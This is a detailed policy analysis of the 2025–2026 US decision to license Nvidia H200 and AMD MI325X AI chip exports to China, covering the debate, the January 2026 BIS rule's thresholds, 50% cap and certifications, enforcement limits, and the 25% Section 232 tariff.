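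A single year is too short to test whether access to American chips creates lasting dependence, but it should be clear in 2026 whether Beijing kept supporting its own chipmakers after the offer, as predicted. The first sign that it would came on December 12, when Bloomberg reported that China was considering up to $70 billion in incentives for its chip industry. Huang's warning about DeepSeek is also specific enough to check against DeepSeek's releases.

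Some critics accepted part of the argument. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, agreed that the competition depends on "whose ecosystem drives adoption and innovation globally", but he objected to what he called the administration's "haphazard and transactional" approach (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner's Statement on Trump's Greenlighting of Nvidia H200 Chips to China*, 2025). Feith argued that supporters were looking at the wrong market and should look instead at the American share of the world's chips, cloud services and AI models. Chinese companies with more Nvidia chips, he argued, could compete better for all three.

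### Taking revenue and scale from Huawei

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became the White House's adviser on AI, made a related argument. As early as July 2025, he said the US should compete with Huawei and take market share from it (Lowe, 2025, *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*). A chip company needs sales to pay for its next design, and its factories produce fewer faulty chips as they gain experience. On this view, every order Nvidia won in China would slow Huawei's progress.

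The failure of the H20 made the case for allowing the H200 look more urgent. Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero (Ma, 2025, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*). Some White House officials thought the H20's absence had given Huawei breathing space (Albergotti, 2025, *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China*). They hoped the H200 was powerful enough for Beijing to let it in.

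The plan depended on China buying the chips, but four days after Trump's announcement Sacks acknowledged to Bloomberg that "they're rejecting our chips", citing a news article he had seen that day. Selling China "lagging" chips was supposed to take market share from Huawei, but Sacks thought that "the Chinese government has figured that out", according to Transport Topics. He still defended the decision. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Kapoor that Chinese companies wanted the H200 but that "Beijing still has to let them in".

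Sacks's argument is also weaker if Huawei can already sell every chip it makes. H200 imports would then increase China's total supply and might lower prices, but would take little business from Huawei. Moolenaar's letter cited a Wall Street Journal report that China was so short of advanced chips that the government was rationing production at SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker, and giving Huawei priority. The White House forecast for 2026, however, implied that Huawei would have chips to spare, which would make Sacks's argument stronger.

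Other Chinese companies were also expanding. According to Axios' *What to know about Nvidia's Chinese competitors* (2025), Cambricon, a smaller chipmaker, planned to triple its AI chip production in 2026, and its share price had surged in August 2025, when Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20. Supporters of the sales could cite this as evidence that keeping Nvidia out helps its rivals, but by that August Washington was already licensing the H20 and Beijing was the one keeping it out.

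Patel asked Huang how Nvidia's chips could be good enough to win the Chinese market if China would make the same progress without them. Huang said that customers who can't get the better product take the one available. His answer is consistent, but it implies that Chinese developers would be better off with the H200, which is the critics' main worry.

The supporters' most testable prediction is that the H200 will take business from Huawei. China had received none of the chips by April 2026, according to Feith, so Huawei lost no sales to H200 deliveries in the first months of the policy. To explain the delay, Feith suggested that some officials in Beijing may have wanted to make Chinese developers use Huawei chips, while others may have been waiting for Blackwell or already getting better chips by smuggling or renting them. At a hearing on July 14, Kessler gave the first official confirmation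 that shipments had begun, according to Legis1.

### American jobs and research

Trump said the policy would support American jobs, strengthen manufacturing and benefit taxpayers (Boak, 2025, *Trump says he’ll allow Nvidia to sell advanced chips to ‘approved customers’*). Nvidia repeated the point about jobs when BIS issued its rule in January. Rich McCormick, a Georgia Republican, told a House Science Committee hearing that the change was good "for business, for Nvidia, for America" (The Star, 2026, *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China*).

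Huang had valued China's data center market at $50 billion for 2025. Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence expected the H200 to bring Nvidia about $10 billion a year if Beijing accepted it. That would be a little over 4% of Nvidia's yearly revenue at its late 2025 sales rate.

Oren Cass, chief economist of the conservative think tank American Compass, rejected the related claim that chip companies need Chinese profits to pay for research. He pointed out that they were already among the world's most valuable and profitable companies and had no trouble attracting investment. The claim about manufacturing is also hard to support, since TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan. Chris McGuire, a former US official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, found it paradoxical that the administration was using tariffs to bring factories home while helping China build data centers, which Huang calls the "factories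 of the future".

Cass also objected that a chip made for China could mean one fewer for an American buyer. Nvidia had repeatedly said that it was sold out, and the whole industry was short of high-bandwidth memory and of capacity to package it with processors. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, replied at the Science Committee hearing that the US was not "opening the floodgates". The new rule capped exports to China at half of the volume sold to US customers and required exporters to show that their sales would not reduce US supply.

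If Cass is right, large H200 shipments to China would lead to longer waits or higher prices for American buyers. Observers could look for both, but demand for AI chips was rising so fast that it would be hard to blame any particular shortage on those exports.

### Selling only an older generation

Supporters also argued that the US would keep its lead because it was holding back its best products. The White House estimated that American customers would have an 18-month advantage over Chinese ones. Sacks called the H200 a "lagging" technology, and Kratsios called it "suboptimal". Kratsios said the "crown jewel technologies", Blackwell and Rubin, would stay out of China.

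Nvidia introduced the H200 in 2023 and began shipping it in 2024, so it was not new. But allowing it was a large shift from July 2025, when Lutnick had defended the H20 as only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. In December, the Office of Senator Jack Reed's *Reed & Congressional Colleagues Warn Trump’s U-Turn on AI Chip Sales* described the H200 as Nvidia's second most powerful chip. The ranking depends on whether one counts generations or individual products, but the H200 is closer to the top than the H20 was.

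McGuire instead compared the H200 with what China could make for itself. He wrote that it was better than any chip Huawei planned to make for at least two years, and that Huawei's chips for 2026 would be weaker than its best existing ones. If he is right, the H200 is further ahead of China's chips than Lutnick's "one step ahead" required. McGuire added that the US had kept older chips from China because a developer can combine many of them into a data center capable of training the most advanced models.

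Huang unintentionally supported him by telling Patel in April 2026 that "today's models are largely trained on Hopper", the generation to which the H200 belongs. Huang meant that China's own chips, which he considered comparable to Hopper, were already good enough. But a chip that developers recently used to train leading models is very valuable to a buyer, even if Nvidia now sells something better.

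This objection is about the United States' lead over China in total computing power. McGuire, Finer, Feith and Cass all regard that lead as the main American advantage in AI, because China has plenty of engineers, data and electricity. Cass told the House committee that his argument was the administration's own. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had called denying adversaries advanced computing power a matter of "geostrategic competition and national security".

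Chinese developers have described the same shortage. According to Pottinger, Lin Junyang of Alibaba told a conference at Tsinghua University on January 10 that there was at most a 20% chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI said that the gap with the US "might even be widening". They had a motive to complain, since they may have wanted Beijing to let them import chips. But in July 2024, well before Washington offered the H200, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said that export bans were his company's problem and that money never had been.

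One defense of the sales, which Albergotti reported some White House officials believed, was that the controls had more or less failed because DeepSeek and Alibaba had built world-class models in spite of them. But Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, had argued in earlier testimony that without the controls the first cluster of a million AI chips might well have been built in China. Strong Chinese models show that the controls did not stop Chinese developers, but they can't show how much further those developers would have got with more chips, and nothing that happens in 2026 can settle that.

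Kratsios pointed instead to limits on the new sales. Besides the cap on volume, he said that Chinese companies could use the H200 only in China and not, for example, in a data center in Malaysia. This restriction addressed McGuire's fear that China would use American chips to compete with American cloud companies abroad, but it would not stop a Chinese company from using the H200 at home and sending other chips overseas.

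McGuire also wrote that if Nvidia exported three million H200s to China in 2026, this would at least triple the computing power that China could add domestically that year, and companies such as DeepSeek might close the gap with leading American developers. China had received none by April, so a total of three million for the year was already unlikely.

The argument for allowing the H200 because it is an older-generation chip will eventually apply to Blackwell too. Michael Horowitz, also at the Council on Foreign Relations, predicted that China might refuse the H200 and then ask for Blackwell. Liu thought Beijing had learned that Washington would back down under pressure, and that this would weaken future controls. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused the administration of using export controls as "a bargaining chip in tariff negotiations". Finer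 said Chinese officials had sought the same kind of deal from Biden, who refused to link national security controls to commercial disputes.

### Military use

The most common objection from members of both parties was that the chips would strengthen China's armed forces. Pottinger said they would benefit fields including nuclear weapons, cyber warfare, autonomous drones, electronic warfare and biological warfare. Eight Democratic senators, including Reed and Warren, said in a joint statement that the H200 would help China's military make its weapons "more lethal". Moolenaar, a Republican, wrote that the Communist Party would use the chips for its military and for "totalitarian surveillance".

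Horowitz thought timing made this more serious. Competition for AI customers may last decades, but many US military leaders believe that Xi wants his forces to be capable of invading Taiwan by 2027. Horowitz also cited research showing that China's military was looking for Nvidia chips.

When Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, raised nuclear weapon design and military logistics at the Science Committee hearing, Kratsios replied that the Chinese "already have access to chips that can work on all these". His answer is persuasive for tasks that need only a modest number of chips, because a military can get those from domestic suppliers or smugglers, but much weaker for work in which more chips produce better results. The January rule barred military use, though critics doubted that the US could enforce the ban.

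Cyberattacks are an example of such work. Shortly before Huang's April interview, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public because the model could find security flaws in software. Patel argued that American developers reached this capability first because they had more chips, and that their lead gave American companies time to fix their software. He added that each copy of such a model needs chips to run, and that a million copies would be far more dangerous than a thousand.

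Patel also recalled that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who supports the controls, had likened selling chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the missile casings. Huang called such comparisons "lunacy". He said that Anthropic had trained Mythos on a "fairly mundane" amount of computing power, which China already had in abundance. He also said that American and Chinese researchers should talk and agree on what not to use AI for. By Huang's reasoning, the same objection could be made to selling China memory chips or electricity.

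Patel said that any additional computing power helps to train a better model and run more copies of it, though he was not claiming that China would win once it passed some threshold. Huang answered that any additional sale also helps the American technology industry. Both statements can be true, so the disagreement is about how large each effect is, and neither man gave a figure. When pressed to acknowledge the downside of selling, Huang pointed to the harm of abandoning the world's second-largest computing market. He predicted that in a few years, when the US wanted to spread its technology through India, the Middle East and Africa, it would regret having given that market up.

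## The January 2026 rule and its license conditions

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the rule in the Federal Register on January 15, 2026, and it took effect the same day. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from having to invite public comment first, and BIS can amend or withdraw the rule just as quickly.

The rule allows case-by-case review of license applications to export some AI chips to China and Macau, but it does not itself approve any sale. To qualify for this review, the exporter must provide nine certifications, which are formal statements to the government, several with supporting data. The exporter can file them with the application or commit to filing them before the chips leave the US. Otherwise, the presumption of denial still applies.

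The document has a preamble, in which BIS explains its intentions, and the amended regulations, which are legally binding. The two differ in several places, and one difference may affect whether hundreds of thousands of chips can be exported.

### The two thresholds

To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. A chip that reaches either limit stays under a presumption of denial.

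The H200, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s, is about a quarter below both ceilings. The MI325X only just fits. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China* puts its speed at 1,300 trillion operations per second. At 16 bits, that gives:

1,300 × 16 = 20,800

AMD's more exact figure of about 1,307 trillion gives a TPP of roughly 20,900, less than 1% below the ceiling. The chip's memory bandwidth is 6,000 GB/s, about 8% below the limit.

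The B200, one of the first Blackwell chips, does about 4,500 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, according to the Institute for Progress study *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer for the United States?* (2026). The chip's TPP is therefore 4,500 × 8 = 36,000, and its memory bandwidth is about 8,000 GB/s, so it fails both tests.

| Chip | TPP | Total DRAM bandwidth (GB/s) | Eligible for case-by-case review |
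|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | about 15,800 | 3,350 | yes |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | yes |
| MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | yes |
| B200 | about 36,000 | about 8,000 | no |

BIS seems to have set the rule's limits to fit the two chips it names. The law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher called the rule "relatively narrowly tailored" to them in *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026). The H100 also qualifies, as do some other AMD chips. But the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, assumed in *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) that the administration would license only the H200 and the MI325X, because only those two also fall under the new tariff.

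The thresholds alone would allow a weakened Blackwell. A chip with exactly half the B200's speed and bandwidth would pass, with a TPP of 18,000 and a bandwidth of 4,000 GB/s. BIS's summary of the rule adds the condition that the chip must have been commercially available in the US when BIS published the rule, but the amended regulations omit it. They limit exports of each chip to half of its US sales, which, as Tom's Hardware pointed out, effectively rules out chips made only for China, such as the A800, H800 and H20. If Nvidia first sold a weakened Blackwell in the US, the chip's eligibility might depend on how much weight officials gave to the condition in the summary.

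### What stays under a presumption of denial

Case-by-case review applies only to chips exported from the United States to users in China (including Hong Kong) and Macau. It doesn't extend to Russia, Iran or the other members of Country Group D:5.

Shipments to China from any country other than the US also stay under a presumption of denial. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so officials will normally refuse to let it be shipped directly from there to China. To avoid that presumption, an exporter has to bring the chips into the US, pay a duty on entry, and ship them to China from there.

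The same presumption covers transfers within China. A Chinese company that wants to sell its H200s to another Chinese company needs a new license, which BIS will normally refuse. This keeps the chips with the buyer that officials reviewed and prevents a legal second-hand market.

BIS also kept the presumption of denial for sales to sites outside China that belong to companies headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent there. For example, an application to send H200s to an Alibaba data center in Hangzhou could get case-by-case review, but one for an Alibaba data center in Malaysia would face a presumption of denial.

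The restriction is backwards if the main danger is that China's military will use the chips, because US officials would probably find it easier to inspect a building in Malaysia than one in China. It makes more sense as protection for American cloud companies abroad. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "a double-edged sword". He writes in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* that it also ensures Chinese companies will use all the chips inside China, for training and other sensitive work.

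On May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed in guidance that sales of advanced AI chips to subsidiaries of Chinese companies need a license wherever the subsidiaries are. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that an 18-month gap in enforcement might have let Chinese companies buy Blackwell chips without licenses. Administration officials disputed whether the gap ever existed, and the written rules support them. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), a January law firm summary, explains that in May 2025 the administration stopped enforcing a worldwide license requirement for these chips but continued to enforce the separate one for Chinese companies abroad. Some exporters may still have misunderstood or disobeyed the remaining requirement.

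### American customers first

The exporter has to certify that the US has enough of the product that the exports will not cause "any delay" to existing or new American orders, allowing for normal lead times. The certification covers orders for any of the exporter's "advanced-node integrated circuits", not just the chip it wants to export. IFP notes that this category includes gaming chips and server processors. Nvidia therefore has to certify that selling H200s to China will not delay any American order for Blackwells.

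The exporter must also certify that production for China won't divert foundry capacity from similar or more advanced chips for users in the US. Foundries make chips that other companies have designed, and the main foundry for these chips is TSMC.

BIS did not explain how to tell whether a sale causes a delay or a diversion. IFP proposed assessing existing stock and new production separately. Nvidia reportedly had about 700,000 H200s in stock in late 2025, and IFP found only weak public evidence that selling them to China would deprive American buyers. Recorded combined sales of the H100 and H200 fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, as customers moved to Blackwell.

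Price complicates the question of whether a sale to China diverts chips from American customers. Chinese buyers were reportedly paying about $27,000 per chip, while online prices in the US were about $30,000 to $34,000, though some customers could reportedly get the chip for under $20,000. IFP would count a sale as a diversion if even one American customer wanted the chip at the Chinese price and couldn't get it. That is arguably stricter than the regulation, which refers to delayed orders, because a customer who finds the price too high may never place an order.

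For new production, IFP's evidence is much stronger. An H200 needs six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and a B200 needs eight stacks of the same type. If memory makers can't increase their output, the 600,000 stacks in 100,000 H200s are 600,000 that Nvidia can't put into B200s, which is enough for 75,000 of them. In trillions of 8-bit operations per second, the trade looks like this:

- China gains 100,000 × 1,979 = about 198 million
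- the US loses 75,000 × 4,500 = about 338 million

The US would give up about 1.7 times as much computing speed as China would gain. This is an upper limit because it assumes a fixed memory supply. But all three major memory makers had sold their 2026 output in advance, and TSMC's chief executive had said that demand for its most advanced production was about three times capacity. Nvidia's behavior also suggests a trade-off. In early March 2026, while waiting for Beijing to allow imports, it reportedly moved capacity from the H200 to Vera Rubin, its next generation. IFP concluded that the roughly 250,000 H200s Nvidia had made since the start of the year had probably displaced chips for American customers.

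Memory makers aren't usually called foundries, so the foundry certification may not cover a memory shortage. Nvidia could still breach the certification about orders if using memory for H200s delayed its deliveries of Blackwells in the US.

CNAS thought exporters could not credibly meet the supply conditions while so much of the supply chain was sold out. McGuire wrote that a faithful application of the rule would probably block most or all exports. The plain words "any delay" support their view, at least for newly made chips. But BIS had approved licenses for hundreds of thousands of chips by May 2026, so it either read the condition more loosely or accepted that the exporters could sell from stock.

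### The 50% cap

The regulations also cap exports of each chip model. An exporter must show that the total TPP of the chips exported to China and Macau will be no more than 50% of the total TPP of the same chips shipped to customers for use in the US. The US total runs from the chip's first commercial shipment there to the date of the license application. The exporter reports how many units it has shipped for use in the US, as well as the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth and capacity, link speed and peak power consumption. It also explains any changes to the chip since its launch.

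Suppose that Nvidia has shipped 1.6 million H200s to American customers, each with a TPP of 15,800:

- total TPP in the US: 1,600,000 × 15,800 = 25.28 billion
- half of that: 12.64 billion
- H200s allowed for China: 12.64 billion ÷ 15,800 = 800,000

Both sides of the comparison involve the same chip, so its TPP cancels out and the cap is half the number sold in the US. If Nvidia had already exported 300,000, it could export 500,000 more. Selling another 100,000 in the US would raise the cap by 50,000.

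BIS's preamble describes the cap differently, as a limit on "aggregate shipments of the product", with no mention of TPP or a starting date. For identical chips, counting units or TPP gives the same answer. The starting date matters a great deal because Americans bought most of their H200s before 2026. If the cap were half of current sales, Nvidia could have sent China at most 11,500 H200s in the last quarter of 2025, even if all 23,000 H100s and H200s sold that quarter had been H200s for American users. The binding text counts from launch, so Nvidia can use its American sales from 2024 to justify exports in 2026.

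Covington describes the cap as a limit on chips exported "under the license", which could allow each of several licenses to reach the full 50%. The regulation refers to chips "exported to China or Macau", which more naturally means a single limit on all exports of a chip model.

Nvidia and AMD don't publish US sales by model, so outsiders have to estimate the cap:

- CNAS assumed that Nvidia had sold two million H200s by the end of 2025, 85% of them in the US. That allows 850,000 for China, or the equivalent of about 890,000 once AMD's chips are included.
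- IFP assumed that 75% of H200s had gone to the US and got about 787,500 H200s and 29,600 MI325Xs. It put the upper limit for the two chips at about one million.
- McGuire also arrived at about one million H200s, from an estimate of two million sold in the US. The H100, which also qualifies, might add another million.

These figures are close because they rest on similar sales estimates, and the main uncertainty is how many of the chips went to the US. Forecasts of the cap's growth differ more. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, a memo from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), forecast that the cap would at first rise by 150,000 chips a quarter. That would require 300,000 new US sales each quarter, which is hard to believe after a quarter with 23,000. CNAS and IFP expected little growth because US buyers had moved on to better chips.

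In November 2026, Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released BIS's licensing records. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and BIS had approved more than 879,000. The approved total is close to CNAS's estimate of the cap, but the cap applies to each chip model separately.

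The number of AMD chips approved appears to be far above the cap. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists approvals of 75,000 AMD chips for each of four buyers, or 300,000 in all. If those were MI325Xs, BIS approved about ten times IFP's estimate of the cap. Some or all may have been the weaker MI308, which AMD was already licensed to sell to some Chinese customers. The records, dated May 11, mark the transactions as "Approved, not shipped", so AMD could still have stayed within the cap by shipping only some of the chips. BIS approved at most about 580,000 Nvidia chips, which is below every estimate of the H200 cap.

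The cap isn't an absolute limit either. An application that exceeds it goes back to a presumption of denial, which officials can still overcome.

### Who may use the chips

The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence use, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. Under US regulations, military users include the armed forces, the national police and any organization whose activities are intended to support military uses. Companies can't take part in the sale if they are under certain US sanctions or on the Entity List, the US list of foreign organizations that may not receive controlled goods without a license. None of these barred parties may use the chips remotely.

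The rule does not refer to the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies, so a company on that list can still be eligible unless officials conclude that it is a military user under the export regulations. Alibaba and Tencent were on the list when Mast released the records, though some buyers were added to it only after they were approved, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Subsidiaries of companies on the Entity List were also not automatically barred in January 2026, because BIS had suspended its rule on majority-owned companies as part of the autumn trade truce.

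Several of the remaining conditions concern the ultimate consignee, the party abroad that finally receives the chips. The exporter must obtain and send BIS a description of the consignee's "Know Your Customer" procedures, which are how the consignee checks who uses its chips and for what purposes. The preamble calls for "rigorous" procedures, but the binding text requires only a description and sets no minimum standard. Officials can still refuse a license if they find the procedures weak.

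If other companies will rent the chips over a network, the exporter must list any of these remote end users that are located in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or that have their headquarters or ultimate parent there. For a large cloud company, the list could be very long and would change constantly as customers came and went. The certification covers "intended" users, and the regulation doesn't set a schedule for updating the list.

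Companies that rent out the chips also face limits on the models trained on them. They need BIS's agreement to transfer a model's weights to any end user not disclosed in the license. They also may not give a barred party access, even indirectly, to a model trained on the chips. A Chinese cloud company that let the army use a chatbot trained on its H200s would break this condition, even if the army never rented a chip.

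Read literally, the condition on weights also seems to bar these companies from publishing an open model trained on the chips, because anyone could then download the weights. Alibaba, one of China's largest cloud companies, is also known for its open models. The restriction seems at odds with Huang's argument that the US benefits when Chinese developers build open models on Nvidia chips. But it applies only if the company receiving or using the chips rents out computing power. A developer that used all its H200s for its own work would apparently not have to make either promise about models.

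The exporter must also describe the consignee's physical security. The regulations again set no minimum requirements, such as guards, locked server rooms or regular inventories.

### Laboratory testing in the United States

An independent laboratory must review every shipment before it leaves the US, and the exporter must file the laboratory's confirmation with BIS before exporting. According to the preamble, the laboratory can test a representative sample from a batch rather than every chip.

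The laboratory must be headquartered in the US, do the testing there, and not be under Chinese control. It may not own a stake in any party to the sale or earn anything from the export apart from its testing fee. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, and an exporter using it then loses case-by-case review until it finds another.

The tests confirm that the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and link speed are no higher than the application states. This would catch an exporter who tried to pass off a Blackwell as an H200, or who sent a faster version than the one the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had approved. BIS said in its press release that the tests would verify a chip's "performance and security", but the regulation requires only performance tests, which don't show who will use the chip.

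The H200's specifications were already well known, so laboratory tests are unlikely to reveal much new. CNAS and IAPS both suggest that the tests also serve to bring the chips into the United States, where the government can charge an import duty and avoid the constitutional ban on taxing exports.

### Whether BIS can enforce the conditions

BIS stated in the regulation that it "will routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" of the certifications by any method it considers appropriate. Its ability to confirm them depends on who holds the evidence.

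| Condition | Main evidence | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip performance | test results | US laboratory |
| 50% cap | sales and export records | exporter, US customers, US government |
| No delay to US orders | order books, delivery times | exporter, US customers |
| No diversion of foundry capacity | production plans | exporter, TSMC |
| No military or listed users | ownership records, intelligence, buyer's statements | US government, Chinese buyer |
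| Customer screening and remote users | buyer's procedures and customer records | Chinese buyer |
| Limits on trained models | network and access records | Chinese buyer and its customers |
| Physical security | buyer's description, site visits | Chinese buyer |

The cap is the easiest limit on sales to check, because BIS can compare Nvidia's sales records with the licenses BIS has issued. Establishing that chips sold in the US stayed there is harder. The smugglers in Operation Gatekeeper allegedly relabeled Nvidia chips in American warehouses. If an exporter counts two smuggled chips as American sales, the cap rises by one, so smuggling can slightly increase legal exports.

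In March 2026, after an indictment involving the American server maker Super Micro Computer, Republican Senator Jim Banks and Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Lutnick to pause all licenses for advanced Nvidia chips bound for China and Southeast Asia. They wrote that BIS could no longer rely on "assurances from executives who have a financial stake in the outcome", according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Export Licenses Must Be Paused, Senators Tell Lutnick* (2026).

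IAPS argued that BIS cannot verify the supply certifications unless an American customer complains and shows that exports caused its delay. Foundries have even less reason than customers to report a problem. IFP was more hopeful and drafted questions for BIS to ask exporters, TSMC and memory makers about prices, order backlogs and capacity. IAPS probably overstates the difficulty, because BIS can ask these questions before it grants a license, when the exporter has a strong reason to cooperate. But officials would still have to judge what a factory would otherwise have made. McGuire doubted that the Commerce Department could ever prove that a certification was knowingly false.

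BIS has much less power to enforce the license conditions once the chips are in China. IAPS pointed out that the H200 has no "kill-switch", so BIS can't turn it off if the buyer breaks a promise. IAPS also doubted that BIS would detect a transfer of model weights over a Chinese network, and thought that the threat of refusing future sales would mean little to a company that had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips. BIS's approvals of 75,000 chips for several large buyers weaken this last point, since these companies would probably want more and better chips later, but the threat works only if BIS finds out about the violation.

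CNAS called the safeguards "almost entirely unenforceable", partly because Chinese companies would have to screen and report their own customers even when this conflicted with Communist Party instructions. Chinese law also requires these companies to assist the military and security services. CNAS added that civilian and military suppliers are hard to tell apart. It cited research by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology showing that, among organizations that had won more than one AI contract from China's military, nearly three-quarters were civilian companies that reported no state ownership.

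CNAS suggested requiring chips to report their location, using technology that Nvidia had reportedly developed. The reports could reveal that someone had moved H200s to a military site, but not that a military user was renting them over the internet. Beijing would probably object, because its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over this kind of tracking in July 2025.

Democratic Senator Chris Coons went further in a May 2026 letter to Lutnick, arguing that the Chinese Communist Party and the military have so much control over China's private sector that selling these chips to any Chinese company is a serious risk (Office of Senator Coons, 2026). If he is right, better customer screening would not remove that risk.

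The administration's main answer was that individual licenses would have stricter terms than the rule. At a hearing on February 10, Lutnick called the terms "very detailed" and said that Nvidia "must live with" them, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia must live with guardrails around its AI chip sales to China* (2026). When a questioner asked whether he trusted the Chinese to obey the restrictions, he deferred to Trump.

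Some evidence suggests that the terms were demanding. A week earlier, Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Chip Sale to ByteDance Subject to US Govt Conditions* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the government was ready to let ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, buy H200s, but that Nvidia had not accepted the customer-screening requirement as drafted. Nvidia would have had little reason to resist the requirement if it were a formality. But even if a term is burdensome for Nvidia, BIS may not be able to enforce it against a company in China.

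*US Chips and China*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis, is milder than the other think tanks' assessments, describing the controls as still in place but now "conditional and administratively dense". Some Republicans in Congress also cautiously welcomed the conditions. At a House hearing on January 14, Mast answered Democratic critics by pointing to the ban on military users, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, said he appreciated the rule but that regulations "are only as good as your willingness to enforce them".

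*Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, reported that Congress was about to give BIS at least $10 million to enforce restrictions on the users and uses of advanced chips. But BIS also lost nearly a fifth of its licensing staff, according to Tom's Hardware's *US export control agency has lost nearly a fifth of its licensing staff*. In the rule, BIS estimated that the changes would add a total of 28.3 hours of paperwork for about 100 additional applications. That is about 17 minutes each, which seems too little time to collect evidence on order books, foundry capacity and lists of cloud customers, though agencies often treat such estimates as a formality.

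Officials may also have had less time to examine the evidence than the conditions imply. In November 2026, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cited three people with knowledge of the matter who said Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

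## The 25% tariff on chips bound for China

Proclamation 11002 imposes the 25% charge that Trump announced in December, taxing the chips when they enter the United States on their way to China. The January rule is a separate document and does not charge exporters anything.

Trump signed the tariff proclamation on January 14, 2026, one day after BIS released the rule, and both took effect on January 15. People often assume the tariff came several days after the rule, probably because the Federal Register, the government's official journal, published the rule on January 15 but didn't print the proclamation until January 20. *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026) contains the proclamation's full text and technical annex.

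The proclamation mentions neither China nor the export rule. The accompanying White House fact sheet names the H200 and the MI325X, as the trade law firm Cassidy Levy Kent notes in *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced* (2026). CNAS concluded that the rule and the tariff together amount to a 25% export fee.

### The Section 232 investigation

Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict or tax imports that threaten national security. The Commerce Department must first investigate, but it doesn't have to show that another country broke a trade commitment or that imports injured an American industry. BIS opened its investigation of chips on April 1, 2025. Lutnick sent Trump the report on December 22, two weeks after Trump announced the H200 decision.

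According to the proclamation, the department found that the United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips but fully manufactures only about 10% of those it needs. It concluded that this dependence threatens the supply of weapons, power grids, communications networks and medical equipment. Lutnick recommended acting in two phases. In the first, the government would negotiate with chipmaking countries and immediately put a 25% tariff on a "very narrow category" of AI chips. In the second, it would impose much broader tariffs, with relief for companies that invest in American production.

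The narrow tariff is an odd response to these findings about American dependence on foreign chips, because the proclamation exempts almost all the chips that Americans use. It taxes a covered chip only if importing it does not help build up the US technology supply chain. An H200 that stops at an American laboratory before going on to Shenzhen doesn't help, so its importer owes the duty. The Commerce Department had not published its report when the tariff took effect, so outsiders could not see how the department got from a general shortage of American factories to a tax on two products.

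### From Taiwan to China by way of the United States

A legally exported H200 reaches China in five steps:

1. TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan.
2. Nvidia, or a company working with it, brings the chip to the United States and declares it to US Customs and Border Protection under tariff heading 9903.79.01, the code for chips that owe the duty.
3. The importer pays 25% of the chip's customs value.
4. An independent American laboratory tests the chip or a sample from its batch.
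5. The exporter files the laboratory's confirmation with BIS and ships the chip to the buyer named in its license.

The rule lets an exporter get a license before the test if it commits to filing the results before shipment. The license seems to come first in practice, since BIS had approved licenses for hundreds of thousands of chips by May 2026, when few or none had shipped. *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, by the law firm White & Case, puts the license after the test.

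Nvidia has no commercial reason to ship the chips through the United States, since a direct flight from Taiwan to China is shorter and involves no US duty. But applications to ship them from any other country still face a presumption of denial, as The National Law Review's *Trump Administration Adopts a Dual-Track Approach to Restore U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership* (2026) notes.

The government can tax the chips as imports when they enter the United States, and the importer owes the duty then, before the export begins. The constitutional ban on export taxes does not cover import duties, and Congress has delegated part of its power over those duties to the president through Section 232.

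The proclamation also bars drawback for this tariff. Under drawback, a long-standing part of US customs law, a company that exports goods it previously imported can normally get back up to 99% of the duty. The government would have kept only about $50 of a $5,000 duty on an H200 once the chip went to China.

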